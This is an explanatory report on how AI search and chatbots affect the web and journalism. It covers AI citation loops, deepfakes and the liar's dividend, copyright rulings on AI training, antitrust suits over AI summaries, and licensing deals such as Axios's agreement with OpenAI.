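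The cause was articles based on the models' own answers, rather than AI writing in general. In one version of the test, models cited those articles 39% of the time, compared with 9% for other AI-written pages and 7% for human ones. Almost none of the questions in that version had collapsed at the start, even though AI had written about 40% of the original sources. Graphite also added no new human pages during the simulation, and its articles answered exactly the question that it then asked again. Such a closed loop would be rare in real search engines. Graphite also has a commercial interest in the result, because its clients pay for advice on visibility in AI search, and that advice is worth more if a single well-placed page can change an answer.

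A more direct concern is that readers who use a chatbot to avoid AI-written pages may be getting summaries of such pages. Graphite's detector flagged as AI-written 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in response to Graphite's questions in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. The share for all searches may be lower, because many of the questions asked for the best product or business, a subject marketers have good reason to write about.

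### Is doubt a greater danger than fakes?

Readers who learn that AI fakes are common may also stop believing true things. Axios' *Trump speeds AI-driven truth decay* (August 2024) made this argument after Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport. Axios named no author and thanked Rosenberg only as an editor of the newsletter.

The argument is that warnings about deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings or pictures of real people, prepare the public for fakes but also teach people that any recording might be fake. A politician recorded saying something damaging can then call the recording a fake, and supporters have a reason to agree. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Some people charged over the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol claimed in court that photos of them were AI-generated.

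Trump's claim was not a very good test because it was easy to refute. Harris's campaign told NPR that a staff member had taken the photo and that nobody had altered it with AI, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Many people there had also taken their own pictures. Axios expected denials to work better against a secret recording of a private conversation, which has no crowd of witnesses.

Three weeks earlier, in *The AI-generated disinformation dystopia that wasn't* (2024), Axios had reported that deepfakes had yet to cause the catastrophe experts predicted. After the attempt to assassinate Trump that July, news outlets quickly exposed a doctored picture of smiling Secret Service agents. Most viral falsehoods about breaking news still relied on real material in a false context, such as an old photo with a new caption. Conspiracy theories about the gunman mostly didn't depend on pictures.

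The two pieces are compatible, since fakes can fail to fool people and still make them suspicious. But the July report raises a problem for the August one. If people don't need AI to spread falsehoods, they don't need it to deny the truth either. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* describes politicians learning to deny something, blame AI and move on. Yet in one of its examples, in which Trump mixed up Greenland and Iceland on video, the White House press secretary simply said he hadn't. AI gives liars a better excuse, but it is hard to tell how many more people believe them as a result.

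By 2026 political campaigns and officials were using AI more openly. In January the White House shared a realistic altered image of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, in tears after her arrest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's use of AI images pushes new boundaries, further eroding public trust* (2026). In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton ran an advert in which an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered Talarico's own remarks with some wording changed and some context missing, so it would be hard to call the advert simply true or false. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) quotes Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher, who warns that such an advert can leave viewers with bad feelings about a politician even if they know it is synthetic. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Axios he still thought the main harm was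 that people dismiss real evidence. Both experts spoke before the vote, and their judgements don't show that either kind of deception changed a result.

The clearest support for the argument about doubt came in July 2026, from two photos of Senator Mitch McConnell. The first, a fake that showed him on life support, spread widely until detection tools found an invisible watermark that some AI generators add to their pictures. His office then released a real photo to end the rumours about his health. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others gave a low probability that AI had made it, but none could prove it was genuine, according to Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*. A missing watermark doesn't prove that a picture is real, because not all AI generators add one.

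## Can lawsuits and licensing deals pay for what AI takes from the web?

In April 2023, Rosenberg used a Washington Post tool to look for his own writing in a public collection of web pages that is widely used to train AI. The collection held much of the blog he had written for 15 years and, it seemed, most of his work for Salon. He wrote about this in "How AI tapped our brains", which Axios (2023) credited to him.

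Rosenberg argued that people had written their blogs, web pages and Reddit threads "for one another, not for AI". Without realising it, they had also built a database of human expression, and chatbots learned from it how to complete a sentence. Photographers and illustrators noticed this first, because AI image generators became popular before chatbots did. He mentioned a legal fight over whether this was "fair use or theft", but didn't say which he thought it was.

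The question affects far more people than the publishers who can afford to sue. The Post counted more than half a million personal blogs in the collection. American law gives bloggers copyright in a post as soon as they write it, but they have to register it before they can sue, and probably few have. People who post on someone else's site have even less say. In 2024 Google made a deal with Reddit to train AI on its users' posts, reportedly for about $60 million a year, according to Axios' *Publishers shift AI ire to Google*, but Google doesn't pay the users who wrote them.

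### What does fair use allow?

Fair use is a US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. Copying that qualifies isn't infringement at all, so the copier needs no consent and owes no payment. Judges decide case by case, weighing four factors, which OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
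2. the nature of the work (copyright protects a novel more strongly than a factual report)
3. how much of the work the copier used
4. the effect on the work's potential market or value.

The arguments about AI are mostly about the first and fourth factors. Under the first, it counts in the copier's favour if the use is transformative, meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or character instead of replacing the original. Google scanned millions of books without permission so that people could search them, and in 2015 an appeals court held that this was fair use. Readers could find out which books contained a phrase, but they couldn't read the books that way.

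Under the fourth factor, copyright owners point to three kinds of harm from AI. A chatbot might reproduce an article so closely that readers don't need the original. Owners lose licence fees when an AI company copies their work for free. And a model might produce so many new works that they crowd out the old ones, even if none is a copy.

This factor helps publishers more than most of the people Rosenberg wrote about. A newspaper can try to show that it lost subscriptions, but a blogger who wrote to connect with other bloggers had no sales to lose, and copyright law has no obvious way to put a dollar value on lost replies.

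### How have judges ruled on training?

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude for copying their books. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative and ruled for Meta.

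The judges disagreed about the crowding-out argument, which lawyers call market dilution. Alsup compared AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write, which may also lead to competing books but isn't a copyright problem. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor because one person with an AI model can produce countless competing works in very little time. He believed dilution would often defeat a fair use defence. Meta won because the authors suing it offered hardly any evidence of dilution, so later plaintiffs know they need to provide it.

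The US Justice Department has since attacked Chhabria's reasoning in a brief that Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* quotes at length. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department argues that, by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway something for everything she later published. It's a good example, but it doesn't really answer Chhabria's worry about volume, because Didion could not have flooded the market for fiction by herself.

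The National Press Foundation's *From Anthropic, to OpenAI, to Midjourney, the Lawsuits are Piling Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' case. Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful, so the settlement covered piracy, not training. It does little for bloggers whose posts were free to read.

Even a payment of that size for training would give each blogger little. Personal blogs made up 3.8% of the text that the Post sorted by subject. If AI companies divided $1.5 billion by word count and blogs received that share, they would get about $57 million in total, or at most $114 each.

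Copyright owners won the first appeals court ruling on AI training, in September 2026. The case involved Ross Intelligence, a start-up whose search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each with a legal question and several passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its research service, Westlaw. Ross advertised its product as a rival to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

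The court held that this was not fair use. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which Ross used the material to compete with its owner for a very similar purpose. The judge also noted that Ross's program was not generative AI, because it only returned existing passages. A chatbot that writes new text has a better claim to be transformative, but one that answers questions about the news may also compete with the newspapers it was trained on. Lawyers expect that argument to be tested soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

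The New York Times is already making a version of this argument. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and on 4 September 2026 each side asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reports that the Times accused the companies of copying its work on a huge scale to build commercial substitutes for it. OpenAI replied that nobody owns the facts in a news story and that studies show ChatGPT's answers do not replace the newspaper. It relied on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, two cases brought by book authors. The Times answered that those authors had not shown that AI competed with their books, and that a New York court should instead follow the Supreme Court and its own appeals court.

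The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, made a similar point in an October brief, arguing that the California rulings don't fit a 2023 Supreme Court decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation (Copyright Alliance, 2026). Warhol had made a portrait from a photograph of the musician Prince, and the foundation licensed it to a magazine, as photographers do with their photographs. The Court held that the portrait's new look didn't justify using the photograph for essentially the same purpose.

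The Justice Department had backed OpenAI the day before the September motions. It argued that if AI companies had to pay for training data, only the largest could afford to, and most of the money would go to old media companies because they have published so much. Kint (2026), who runs a trade body for publishers, objected that the government was using national security to excuse a radical change to fair use. The department's point about competition is harder to dismiss, because a ruling for the Times could leave a few rich AI companies paying a few large publishers and independent writers getting nothing.

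When Rijo (2026) described the case on 2 November in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Stein had still not ruled, and the news publishers were claiming infringement of 10.8 million works. Three days later, Williams (2026) concluded in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted work is lawful.

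### Can publishers sue over AI answers instead?

A ruling on training might not bring back the visitors that websites lose to AI search, because a search engine can fetch a page and summarise it without having trained on it.

Penske Media, the publisher of Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google over its summaries in September 2025. The suit relied on antitrust law instead of copyright law. Antitrust law restricts what dominant companies may do. Publishers complain that Google uses one crawler for both search and AI features, so they find it hard to refuse the AI features without losing their place in search. Neil Vogel, the head of the publisher People Inc., called Google an "intentional bad actor" for this.

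Judge Amit Mehta dismissed Penske Media's case against Google on 30 September 2026, along with a similar one from the education company Chegg. He wrote that the companies had described only an "expectation" that Google would send them visitors if they made their pages free, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). The dismissal was the publishers' second major defeat of the year over AI Overviews (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*).

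This weakens the case of anyone who sues over lost referral traffic. The open web relied for decades on the expectation Mehta described, but hardly anyone put it in a written agreement.

Copyright may offer publishers a better route. The Wikimedia Foundation asked Stein in October for permission to file a brief supporting neither side in the Times case. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks training ChatGPT's models is probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If Stein agreed, OpenAI could keep its models but might still have to pay for some of what they show users. But copyright protects wording, not facts, so a company might avoid paying by having its chatbot paraphrase more thoroughly, which would give readers no added reason to visit the page.

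### Are licensing deals enough?

In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher, in money or services, to use its material. By January 2025, OpenAI had signed deals with roughly 20 media organisations, covering 160 news outlets. That June, in "AI leaves web in the lurch", Axios called such payments "modest" and doubted they could replace the search traffic and advertising income that had kept many publishers going. It expected AI companies to start selling adverts in chatbots but to keep most of the money, because they were spending billions on data centres and their investors wanted rapid growth.

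Axios gave no figures for the deals, and the companies rarely publish any. It also argued from the precedent of Facebook. When Facebook's growth threatened news publishers, the company announced several programmes to pay them, but the support was "fickle and fleeting". In 2019, for example, Facebook signed contracts of about three years with American publishers for a news section, and in 2022 it told them it would not renew.

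Roger Lynch, the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, expects something similar if the courts side with AI companies. He told a conference in September 2025 that publishers might get some money "for a while, and then be left out to dry". A company that can lawfully copy an archive for free has little reason to keep paying for a license. On the same day, the Google executive Markham Erickson said that the tension between fair use and publishers' rights encourages both sides to make deals. If so, AI companies are paying partly to avoid lawsuits, and those deals will lose value if OpenAI wins.

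They could still sell quick and reliable access to future news, which no archive contains. Google's deal with the Associated Press, for instance, provides a live feed for its Gemini app. Most bloggers probably couldn't sell anything similar.

The deals may also affect the lawsuits, because each new one makes it a little easier to argue that a market for AI training licences exists. The Copyright Alliance argues that publishers now have an established market, and that unpaid copying damages it. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected claims for lost training fees. Chhabria thought the argument was circular, since a copyright owner loses a fee only if the law required one. But the judge in the original Ross ruling did count harm to a potential market for training data, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains.

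### Axios's deal with OpenAI

Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, makes a blunter case for signing. "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price, you say yes," he says in Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). VandeHei hopes Congress or the courts will create a way to compensate publishers generally, but he doesn't think Axios should lead that fight, because it is a young company that gives most of its articles away.

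This makes sense for Axios, since it could have refused and seen its free articles copied anyway. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition representing more than 3,000 newsrooms, sees a collective action problem. Each newsroom may do better by taking a deal than by suing, though a deal "benefits you but no one else".

Axios and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement in January 2025. OpenAI would pay for new Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville and give Axios access to its technology. In return, Axios reported, ChatGPT could summarize and quote Axios articles in its answers, with credit and links. In 2026 the companies added nine more local newsletters, for a total of thirteen. Columbia Journalism Review reports that OpenAI may also train its models on Axios's free published articles.

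OpenAI says that by February 2026 Americans were sending ChatGPT a million prompts a week about local news. ChatGPT can't answer them properly if nobody reports that news, so OpenAI is paying to replenish a source it depends on, as Rosenberg's argument suggests it should want to. But it is paying for thirteen newsletters from a publisher it chose, which is much less than supporting the open web.

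The companies won't say how much OpenAI is paying or whether Axios has given up the right to sue. The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* treats the second question as more important. If Axios gave up that right, the payment was partly "the settlement of a case nobody filed". Readers also don't know whether the newsletters could survive without the money. Axios's local business as a whole doesn't make a profit, though Axios says it expected that.

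The agreement gives Axios a conflict of interest because it reports on a company that funds it. It also put Rosenberg in an awkward position, since he oversaw coverage of OpenAI as managing editor for technology. VandeHei, not Rosenberg, had started talking to AI companies about a partnership in late 2023.

Axios disclosed under the June 2025 article that OpenAI could use part of Axios's archive, was helping to pay for four local launches and was providing AI tools. Axios also stated that it has editorial independence, though according to VandeHei the contract is "silent" on that subject because both companies took it for granted. Columbia Journalism Review found that Axios leaves the disclosure out of most of its OpenAI coverage and includes it only in stories about media deals. A reader of an ordinary story about a new OpenAI model would therefore probably not learn of the connection.

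The June article is some evidence that the money hadn't silenced Axios. It appeared less than five months after the deal, named Axios among the publishers OpenAI was paying, and argued that such payments wouldn't save them. Axios has also reported allegations that ChatGPT contributed to teenagers' suicides, which must be much less welcome to OpenAI than doubts about licensing. But readers can't tell which stories an editor dropped or softened, so a few critical articles aren't enough to establish whether the deal has influenced the rest of Axios's coverage.

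### Rosenberg copies his own articles

In July 2026 Rosenberg used an app built by an AI agent to archive his Axios articles. The app took 20 minutes to build and about an hour to debug, and it cost him nothing. It visited the site and downloaded more than 600 articles. As he used it, Rosenberg realised that he was doing what an AI developer would do to take a large amount of Axios's work for training "without, you know, asking". Programs that copy websites are not new, but making one used to require some expertise.

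Rosenberg felt that authors should be able to archive their own work, and most readers will probably sympathise. But an American employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff journalists write, so on the usual terms Axios would own his articles and could license them, as it did to OpenAI.

He also couldn't say exactly what separated his bot from an ordinary reader, whose browser is itself a program that fetches a copy of each page from the server. Fetching 600 pages differs from fetching one in quantity, but he wasn't sure where to draw the line between "human speed" and "bot speed".

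AI companies use the same uncertainty when they compare training to a person reading every book in a library. Justin Hughes, a law professor, told the National Press Foundation's audience that people don't walk into libraries with a miniature high-speed photocopier. That is true, but speed is probably the wrong place to draw the line. Rosenberg's app copied every article faithfully and seems fairly harmless, while someone who slowly retyped the same articles to sell them would be doing something worse. Fair use depends more on what the copier does with the copies and whether that harms the owner, and by that test an author's private archive is very different from a commercial chatbot.

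How quickly and cheaply articles can be copied still affects what a publisher can charge for them. For now, Axios is trying to sell access to articles that one of its former editors could copy in an afternoon for free. Rosenberg expects people to build many more tools for copying articles and thinks working out ownership and payment will take far more hours than the tools save.
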